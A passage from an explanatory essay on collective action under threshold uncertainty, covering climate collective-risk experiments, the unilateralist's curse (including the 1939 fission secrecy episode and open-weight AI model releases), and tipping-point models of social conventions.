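In McBride's experiment with groups of five students, contributions only moderately followed the theory. Students were more likely to contribute when they thought they were more likely to be decisive, but they did not weigh that chance against the cost as the theory requires. McBride also describes a 2001 experiment by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport in which more uncertainty about the threshold could raise contributions when the average threshold was low and reduce them when the average was high.

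### The collective-risk game

In the examples so far, contributors try to gain something. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game about avoiding a loss, with dangerous climate change in mind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes how each of six players started with 40 euros and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

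An equal share of the target is 20 euros, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, a player can expect to keep 4 euros when the risk is 90%, 20 euros when it is 50%, and 36 euros when it is 10%. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half of the groups reached it. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the others fell just short, so their members had contributed but still risked losing the money they had left.

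Players in that game knew the target. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) also let players propose group targets and pledge contributions. Every group that knew the exact threshold reached it, but uncertainty about the threshold generally made success less likely.

### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 40 groups of ten students play a game once. Each student could buy ten chips at 0.10 euros and another ten at 1 euro. Every chip paid 0.05 euros to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost 15 euros. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged individual amounts, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

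When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. These ten groups bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when the threshold was known.

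The collapse happens because an expensive chip costs its buyer more than it returns. The chip costs 1 euro and pays its buyer back 0.05. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip in that range also cuts the chance of losing 15 euros by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15. The buyer gets back 0.20 in total, while the ten members together get 2 euros. So the group does best if it buys all 200 chips, but each member does better by not buying the expensive ones.

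If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip reduces the chance of the loss by ten points, and the buyer gets back 1.55. The break-even width is

$$W = \frac{X}{c - \alpha}$$

where $X$ is each member's loss, $c$ the cost of an expensive chip and $\alpha$ what a chip pays back. Here it is 15 divided by 0.95, or 15.8 chips. With a narrower range, each member has a reason to do their share if the others do theirs. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this as nature enforcing the agreement.

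In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction with ten groups in each of five conditions.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as much as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
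| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row no group avoided it, although the range was only ten chips wider. The results in the first and last rows are the same as in the 2012 paper, so they are probably not a replication.

In this game, cooperation survived when the threshold was known to within 5 chips either way, about 3%, and failed when it was known to within 10, about 7%. Those percentages don't apply to other cases. If each member stood to lose 60 euros instead of 15, the break-even width would be 63 chips, so an adviser should calculate the width for each case.

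### Learning more about the threshold

Groups often get information about a threshold after they have begun to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play for ten rounds. Each player started with 40 dollars and lost 90% of what was left if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was 120 dollars. The others knew only that it was between 0 and 240 dollars, and after five rounds some of them learned a narrower range, either 84 to 156 or 108 to 132.

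The narrower warning increased cooperation and reduced the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably. The wider one did not help. A rough calculation is consistent with these results. If six self-interested players contribute equally, each has a reason to keep contributing until the group's total reaches about 125 dollars with the narrower range, which leaves a 31% chance of catastrophe. With the wider range, they stop at about 99 dollars, which leaves a 79% chance.

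Members can also look for information themselves. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) studied pairs of players who could each put 0, 5 or 10 units into a project that paid 15 to each of them if it succeeded. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20. If both players knew the threshold, they could each put in half of it. Without that knowledge, they risked failure if they put in 5 each and wasting money if they put in 10 each.

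Pairs succeeded 27% of the time when they could learn nothing more. When each player could privately buy a signal that was 90% accurate, the figure rose to 39%. It rose to 50% when players could also see whether their partner had bought a signal, but not the signal itself. Pairs in which both players bought a signal succeeded 69% of the time when they could see each other's decision to buy, and 54% when they couldn't. Players tended to contribute more if their partner had bought a signal and less if their partner hadn't.

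Making purchases visible did not significantly change how many people bought information, so more buying does not explain the gain. Stangenberg and Xu argue that visibility helps players coordinate, because each can take the other's purchase as a sign that they mean to contribute. An organiser could apply this by telling members who else has read the survey of the fish stock. But the experiment involved only pairs, so it is weak evidence about large groups.

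### What to tell the group

Before recommending research into the threshold, an adviser should work out how narrow the range of possible thresholds has to become. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 didn't make groups more successful, but reducing it from 20 to 10 helped a lot. A study that can only achieve the first reduction may still help people prepare for a catastrophe, but it probably won't lead self-interested members to prevent one. The information also has to come early enough for the group to act on it.

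It would be dishonest for an adviser to announce a single threshold if the evidence supports only a range, even though groups cooperate much better when they think they know the threshold. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues object that scientists agree dangerous thresholds exist but disagree about where they are. People given a single number can also be misled about how much is enough. A group that aims for the middle of a range in which every value is equally likely has about an even chance of failing.

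Honest advice should give the whole range, the chance that one more unit makes the difference, and what that chance is worth to the member and to the group. For an expensive chip with a threshold between 100 and 200, once the group's total is within that range, one more unit has a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference, which is worth 0.20 euros to the member and 2 euros to the group. Telling members that their contributions can't matter because nobody knows where the threshold is would be as false as giving them a made-up threshold.

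If the range can't be narrowed enough, the group can set its own target, but naming a number is not enough to ensure that members meet it. The students who faced thresholds between 100 and 200 proposed a total of 166 chips on average and then bought 77. An intermediate goal may help. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, a second threshold halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one.

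A more promising approach is to attach a consequence to the target. Suppose the ten students could sign a pledge to buy all 20 of their chips, and the pledge took effect only if everybody signed. Each would pay 11 euros, get 10 back and avoid losing 15, leaving them 14 euros better off than if nobody bought any chips. An adviser could then truthfully tell each student that their signature was decisive once the other nine had signed, even though nobody knew where the natural threshold was. But a single refusal would stop the pledge from taking effect.

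A penalty avoids that problem if somebody can enforce it. If the others buy all their chips, a student who leaves out the ten expensive ones saves 10 euros and loses 2 in returns and added risk, so a fine of more than 8 euros would remove the temptation. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same approach for climate treaties. They point to the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out, regardless of where the danger point for the ozone layer lay.

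## When one actor can act for the whole group

A single country might be able to cool the planet by putting sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere, whereas it takes many countries to cut emissions enough to prevent dangerous climate change. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that have the technology. Each decides separately whether using it would do the world more good than harm. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

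If any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone, and each follows its own judgement, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. The group then acts too often, even if nobody is selfish and the actors are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize the most.

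### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of $n$ actors has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is 23% for five actors, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly judges the action beneficial 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The group rarely misses a beneficial action, because that happens only if every actor wrongly judges it harmful.

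Real actors often read the same reports and trust the same experts, so their errors are correlated. In the second row of the table, the actors all reach the same verdict from one shared source half of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. Each actor still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| How the actors judge | At least one of 5 favours the harmful act | At least one of 20 does | A majority of 5 does |
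|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 23% | 64% | 0.1% |
| Identically half of the time | 14% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Always identically | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between actors' judgements weakens the unilateralist's curse, since twenty actors who always agree are no more dangerous than one. But it also makes a majority less trustworthy. An adviser should therefore ask how many independent judgements there are, which may be far fewer than the number of actors.

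### Restraint that anyone can break

If the action is harmful, restraint is a public good with a threshold of $k = n$, since all $n$ actors must refrain to provide it. One actor's refusal therefore matters only if everyone else refuses too. If each of the others independently has a 5% chance of acting, the probability that they all refuse is 81% in a group of five, 38% in a group of twenty and 0.6% in a group of a hundred.

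Suppose the action would make every actor lose 100, and whoever takes it gains 20. In a group of twenty, refusing spares an actor an expected loss of 38, so even a self-interested actor should refuse. In a group of a hundred, refusing spares it an expected loss of only 0.6, so it has a reason to refuse only if it values the others' losses at least 31% as much as its own.

The larger the group, the more reliable each member must be. For a 90% chance that nobody acts, each member must refrain with a probability of 99.5% in a group of twenty and 99.9% in a group of a hundred. The chance that someone acts also grows over time, because every member has to keep refraining and one action is enough. If each of five actors has a 1% chance of going ahead in any month, there is a 70% chance that at least one will have done so within two years. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse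 is milder when others can undo the action, though they may waste resources doing so.

When any actor can veto a good project, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, the same arithmetic applies in reverse, and the most pessimistic actor decides whether the project goes ahead.

### The fission secret of 1939

In early 1939 a few physicists realised that a chain reaction in uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi disliked secrecy and thought a bomb unlikely, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked a journal to delay their papers. Niels Bohr, leading British physicists and a group in Washington also agreed to cooperate.

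Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. It had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many. The second paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union.

Joliot believed in open science, and his team also wanted credit and funding, so this is not a pure case of the curse. The French also doubted that everyone else would keep the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it, and an inaccurate news report made them think the Americans had already announced the main result. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible. Joliot's refusal was close to decisive, but nobody had given him good evidence of that.

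In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit found a better procedure. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which would hold back the sensitive ones and publish them later with their original dates, so that authors kept the credit. Within a few weeks, the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research. The procedure was only part of the reason, since France was falling to Germany at the time and several physicists had changed their minds about secrecy.

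### Remedies and what they require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act or veto alone. They should become reluctant enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same. The paper discusses several ways to do this.

| Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
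| Share information and reasoning | Actors who can find each other and talk | The information is itself dangerous, or they still disagree |
| Imagine that one's own choice decides | An estimate of how many others there are and how they choose | The reasoning is too hard for most people |
| Defer to existing laws or customs | An institution that covers every actor | National laws differ, or the institution is biased |
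| Hold a vote and obey it | Communication, and compliance by everyone | One actor ignores the result |
| Act only if a majority would approve | A good guess at the others' views | Optimists assume that others agree with them |
| Let one named actor decide | Agreement on who that is | That actor is biased or mistaken |

The last four let actors believe what they like, as long as they follow the rule when deciding whether to act. A group can also set up a new institution. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until participants at a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

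A vote has to include the right people. Fermi deferred to a majority at Columbia University, but the team that could break the secret was in Paris. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only those able to act may skew the result, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. It also seems unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

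### Imagining that one's own choice decides

This remedy needs no communication, but the reasoning behind it is easy to get wrong. Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish a risky discovery. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding are equally bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time.

1. A scientist with a favourable impression thinks there is a 75% chance that publishing is good. But the decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent.
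2. If the others follow their impressions, their silence means that all fourteen were unfavourable. The chance that publishing is good is then about 1 in 1.6 million, so the scientist should stay silent.
3. If everybody reasons this way, everybody stays silent whatever they think. Silence then reveals nothing, and the scientist should trust the favourable impression after all.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses a result by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to find a way to avoid the unilateralist’s curse. In the symmetric equilibrium, each scientist publishes with a probability of about 15% if their impression is favourable, and never if it is unfavourable. The table compares this rule with others.

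| Rule | Harmful discovery gets published | Beneficial discovery stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each imagines being decisive | 43% | 18% |
| One named scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| The majority decides | 1.7% | 1.7% |

So perfectly rational actors avoid the worst of the curse, but they still do far worse than a vote would. In this example, they even make slightly more mistakes on average than one scientist picked in advance.

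Many people also fail to reason this way. In a voting experiment in Esponda and Vespa's *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), 50% to 80% of participants behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received. An earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), reports that experience and hints about being pivotal did not remove the mistake. People mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events, and less trouble with actual ones. But Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many participants in jury games behaved as if they took into account when their vote would matter, though they largely failed to in one variation.

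An adviser who knows that nineteen others have considered the same action and refused should tell the actor, provided the others don't mind the adviser sharing their decisions. This works better than asking the actor to imagine their refusals.

### When the actors want different things

These remedies address honest mistakes and do much less when actors have different aims. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) reports an experiment in which groups cooled the climate more than was efficient. Allowing players to counteract each other's efforts caused heavy losses and very unequal payoffs.

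In theory, players who want less cooling could pay the others to hold back. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues found in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* that such payments had only a modest effect, especially with many parties. Before recommending deference, an adviser should find out whether the actors disagree about the consequences or about what they want. Evidence can settle a disagreement about consequences, but a disagreement about what they want needs a bargain or a rule that somebody can enforce.

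### Whistleblowers and the bias towards inaction

The principle of conformity could suppress useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The principle could also help harmful groups, such as a criminal cartel whose members hesitate to defect.

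One reply is to count everyone the decision affects, many of whom might have favoured the leak. They could not have voted on it without learning the secret, but Ellsberg could have considered how they would vote if they knew. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests a simpler answer, that many of those who kept quiet were involved in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking would do harm. The curse assumes shared goals, and an actor has much less reason to defer to people who are protecting themselves.

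The essay argues that society already discourages lone action through punishment, loyalty and the ordinary wish to fit in. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have usefully offset such pressures in the past. In one example from their model, each of four actors should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 1. A harmful action worth −1 then happens 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any positive estimate, and a beneficial action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. But if social pressure already stops anyone with an estimate below 2, the beneficial action happens only half the time, and urging more caution would make things worse.

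Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later check exists. Whether such a check exists seems the right test for an adviser to apply. If somebody can stop the action after it starts, the actor needs less agreement from others beforehand.

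A second comment on the essay describes a population in which 90% take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement counts as little more than one opinion, so a lone dissenter may have as much evidence as the majority. The comment recommends thinking independently but acting together, since a group that discourages dissent loses the variety that makes its vote informative.

### Releasing the weights of an AI model

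An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers who publish weights can't take them back. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies, concedes this while arguing against restrictions. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that each developer decides alone whether to publish them, without a shared standard. They describe how OpenAI delayed a release in 2025 for extra safety tests, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

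People disagree about whether releasing a powerful model does more harm than good, which is the situation the curse describes. The letter's signatories expect openness to help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban on open-weight models, but it fears that with biological weapons, attackers would be much faster than defenders. It wants mandatory tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work. Such tests would move part of the decision from the developer to someone else, as Breit's committee did, but a country that stayed out could make them ineffective.

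The effect of withholding a model depends on how likely others are to release one like it, though developers often argue that withholding is pointless because others could. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, two master's students led a project that published a replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about 50,000 dollars and argued that an overwhelming number of others could do the same. If a hundred groups are able to release a model and each has a 5% chance of doing so, at least one almost certainly will. If each has a 0.1% chance, the probability that any of them will is only about 10%, so one group's restraint probably keeps the model private.

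Even when somebody else will eventually release a similar model, withholding one can delay access to its capabilities. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different people would need to get a substitute. With the paper's illustrative figures, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have one after a year, so withholding would delay defenders more. But casual attackers with no other way to get the capability would gain almost all of it from a release. None of the four release policies Commey compares is best in every case, so an adviser has to estimate whom the delay would affect.

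An adviser should also be careful with the claim that a release adds no danger beyond that of existing models. OpenAI reached this conclusion about its 2025 release, perhaps correctly, but Petropoulos and colleagues call the standard a moving target. If every developer applies it, the least cautious one sets the level of risk that the others treat as normal.

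## When one actor's restraint brings others along

A boat owner who stays in harbour may have almost no direct effect on the fish stock but a large indirect one if other owners follow. Advice based only on the owner's own catch would then be wrong. But it is easy to assume that others will follow without knowing how many will. Depending on the group, one person's example may persuade nobody or nearly everybody.

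### How one person can start or stop a chain

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. This is a personal threshold, unlike the provision point of a public good, which applies to the whole group. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

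If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what their group ends up doing.

In the second crowd, a single actor can be decisive. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 joins in anyway. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until that person's decision has brought in all 98 others. In the first crowd, the same decision would not change the final number, because everyone joins in any case.

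A chain reaches all 100 people only if, for every number $L$ from 0 to 99, more than $L$ people have thresholds of $L$ or less. An adviser will almost never know the thresholds that precisely, but large groups may be less fragile than the example suggests. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reports simulations in which thresholds followed a bell curve chosen to make the outcome as sensitive as possible. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation, and the others stalled. When people occasionally acted against their thresholds, about 3% of the time on average, every group of 100 reached full participation within 25 steps. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. One person who fills a gap therefore matters less in a large group, because somebody else will probably fill it by accident.

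### Schelling's diagram

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a similar model in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminar attendance, jaywalking, applause and bank runs among his examples. His diagram for a weekly seminar shows the attendance everyone expects on the horizontal axis and the number of people who would attend given that expectation on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal.

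Suppose the curve for one seminar passes through these points:

| Expected attendance | Number who would attend | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | attendance shrinks |
| 30 | 30 | it stays the same, but only just |
| 60 | 75 | attendance grows |
| 85 | 85 | it stays the same |
| 95 | 88 | attendance shrinks |

Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people come than expected, so expectations rise and attendance grows. Where it is below, attendance shrinks. The seminar will settle at 85 people if it starts with slightly more than 30 and die out if it starts with slightly fewer. The critical mass is 30, where the curve crosses the diagonal from below. If the curve never rises above the diagonal, there is no critical mass and no one's example will start a lasting increase.

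The shape of the good affects the shape of this curve. In 1985 the sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira distinguished goods whose early contributions add the most from goods whose later contributions do. Suppose each contribution costs its giver 4 and adds these amounts to every member's benefit:

| Contribution | Early contributions matter most | Later contributions matter most |
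|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 7 |
| Fifth | 1 | 9 |

With the first kind of good, members have reason to make three contributions in total and no more. An actor who gives early brings in nobody, because the group still stops at three and the early gift only replaces someone else's. With the second kind, nobody gains from making the first or second contribution alone, but each later one leaves whoever makes it better off. An actor who can supply the first two spends 8, the others add three more, and the actor ends up with a benefit of 25. An actor who can supply only one brings in nobody if the others consider only what the next contribution would add.

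### Adding followers to the actor's own effect

In the linear game with 100 players, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.02 to every player. If it brings in $m$ other contributions that nobody would otherwise have made, the contributor gets back

$$0.02\,(1+m)$$

and breaks even when $m$ is 49. A self-interested member therefore needs to bring in half the group.

That is very unlikely when participation is far from a critical mass. Let $s$ be the average number of people whom one more contributor directly persuades to join. Each of them persuades another $s$, and so on, so the total number of followers is $s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots$, or $s/(1-s)$. That comes to 0.25 followers when $s$ is 0.2, one when it is 0.5, and nine when it is 0.9. To get 49 followers, $s$ would have to be 0.98. In Schelling's diagram, $s$ is the slope of the curve, which is below 1, and often far below, wherever participation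 has settled at a stable level.

When a group is close to a critical mass, the adviser should multiply the chance that one more contributor will reach it by the number of people who would then join. Suppose 19 of the 100 players contribute. The adviser thinks the critical mass is equally likely to be any number from 20 to 39, and expects 60 more people to join if the group reaches it. One more contributor has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching it, so the expected number of followers is 3. The contributor can expect to get back 0.08, still far less than the cost. Even if the adviser were certain that one more person would be enough, the return would be only 1.22. A self-interested player should contribute only if the chance of reaching the critical mass is above 82%.

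The followers matter more to someone who cares about the group. With three expected followers, the contributor loses 0.92, while the other 99 players together gain 7.92, minus the 3 that the followers give up. The contribution is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's gain at least 19% as much as their own. If nobody follows, that figure is about half. But if only five people contribute today, one more contributor cannot bring the total to a critical mass of 20 or above, and the adviser should count only the few followers that the slope implies.

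### Experiments on changing a convention

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

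The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less. On average, only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name by the last round. Most of the other players switched in the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%. In two groups of the same size, one succeeded and the other failed with only one fewer confederate. This fits the idea that one person can be decisive but does not prove it, since the two groups also contained different players.

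A few percentage points can matter a lot. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, players remember about 12 encounters and use the name that would have earned them the most in those encounters. If 15% of the people they meet use the new name, the chance that they met it in most of their last 12 encounters is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70, and each player who switches makes further switches more likely.

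Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. The confederates also never gave up and had no money at stake, unlike an actor who loses something by setting an example.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, let first movers emerge on their own. They ran 54 groups, most with 20 students, who were repeatedly paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. The students' payoffs then changed one by one until everyone would earn more from green. But partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour.

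Let $b$ be the gain from choosing the preferred colour, $p$ the largest possible penalty, and $f$ the share of the group that has already switched. Switching then adds $p(1-2f)$ to the expected penalty, so a student who expects to influence nobody should switch once $f$ reaches

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{b}{p}$$

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold. A student who expects to bring the change forward by $\gamma$ rounds should also count the gain from those rounds, replacing $b$ with $(1+\gamma)b$. Going first is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is at least $p/b - 1$.

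| Tipping threshold | Rounds by which a first mover must expect to speed up the change | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.9 | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | about 6 | 0 of 6 |

With the highest threshold, groups stayed with blue long after everyone would have been better off with green. When students could set the penalties themselves, they chose penalties so high that only one group in six changed.

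Other versions kept the threshold at 43% but tried to make students more optimistic. Five of six groups switched after a poll of which colour people preferred, and four of six did when students knew how preferences had developed in other groups. Rewarding the earliest adopters of the winning colour produced instigators in every group, but only three of the six switched. Across all versions, most instigators would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even when they succeeded. An actor considering setting an example at a loss to itself might therefore do better to organise a poll first.

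How many people follow also depends on what following would signal about them. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues put Americans into groups of 12, all Democrats or all Republicans, around the time of the 2020 election. Players earned more when they matched their partner's choice. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers paid a random half of its members to choose the other.

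When the options were the symbols @ and #, many of the remaining members followed. The spread beyond the paid half reached 69% of its possible maximum, so about 85% of players ended up with the new option. When the options were pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump, the payoffs were the same, but the spread was not significantly different from zero. Some of the paid members switched, the remaining members mostly didn't, and the groups kept losing money through mismatches. Likewise, a boat owner's restraint may bring nobody along if others see it as a sign of loyalty to a rival political camp.

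Language models can form and overturn conventions too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs, with a reward for matching. The copies settled on a shared name without central instruction, and a committed minority could replace it. The size of the minority needed varied by model and by name, so a critical share measured with one model doesn't reliably predict the share for another.

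### When restraint costs something even if everyone else joins

In all these games, players gain by matching each other, so once most of the group has switched, even a selfish player gains by switching too. In the linear game, a selfish player gains 0.98 by not contributing, even if the other 99 contribute. The same difference can exist within one industry. An AI company that adopts a rival's safety test because customers have come to expect it is following a convention, while one that delays a profitable product gives its rivals an advantage.

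Costly restraint can still spread through people willing to do their part if others do. Berger, Efferson and Vogt, in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, model such people using a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being worse off than others and, usually less strongly, being better off. Suppose a boat owner who holds back loses $h$, net of their own share of the benefit, and gives another owner $g$. If only one holds back, their payoffs differ by $h+g$. Let $\lambda$ be how much an owner minds each unit of being behind, and $\mu$ how much they mind each unit of being ahead.

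1. If the other owner holds back, following suit costs $h$ but avoids $\mu(h+g)$ of discomfort at being ahead.
2. If the other owner fishes, holding back costs $h$ and adds $\lambda(h+g)$ of discomfort at being behind.
3. Balancing the two cases gives the share of others who must hold back before this owner will:

$$q^* = \frac{h + \lambda(h+g)}{(\lambda+\mu)(h+g)}$$

With $g$ at 0.6, $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 0.6, an owner facing a cost of 0.1 follows once 58% of the others hold back. At a cost of 0.4, the threshold rises to 82%. An owner whose $\mu$ is only 0.3 never follows at the higher cost, because $\mu(h+g)$ is then smaller than $h$. A selfish owner, whose $\mu$ is zero, never follows, whatever the cost.

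People differ in these attitudes, so personal thresholds vary within a group. Berger and colleagues give examples of how the range might shift as an action becomes more demanding, with a critical mass of 10% for switching off the lights in a public bathroom, 50% for taking bottles to a recycling point and 90% for giving up flights. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is plausible that more demanding actions need a larger critical mass. In the model, a group may also have no critical mass at all. It would therefore be a mistake to tell someone considering giving up flights that the rest will follow once a quarter of the population has done so.

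### A public goods experiment in Honduras

One large recent experiment with a public good produced a figure that may not apply to restraint. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports on a linear game that 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played for ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras a round. The organisers doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each lempira returned 0.40 to its giver. Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. A village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions if about 60% of its players (margin of error 55% to 64%) had given more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round.

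Papamichalis and colleagues call this 60% a critical mass, but the evidence for that is weak. The groups of five played separately, and players learned only their own group's results, so contributions could not spread through a village during the game. Villages that started with many generous players may simply have ended with many. Players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras also tended to raise their contributions, and those who gave more tended to lower them. Contributions near a critical mass should move away from it. In Schelling's diagram, 5.75 would be a stable point like 85 in the seminar example, rather than a tipping point like 30.

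The paper's estimates of how much players influence each other also differ. In one analysis, the others' previous contributions had practically no effect on what a player gave. In another, which Papamichalis and colleagues consider better evidence of cause and effect, players matched a change in the others' average almost one for one.

The two estimates lead to opposite advice. Suppose a player gives one extra lempira in a single round, at a net cost of 0.60. If the others match changes in the average they see, each of the four gives 0.25 more in the next round, which returns 0.40 to the player, and slightly less in the round after that, which returns another 0.30. The player has then got back 0.70, more than the gift cost. If the others don't respond, the player loses the 0.60. An adviser can't tell from this experiment which advice is right, and even the optimistic result comes from groups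 of five, in which each player's contribution makes up a quarter of the average any other player sees.

### Penalties and published figures

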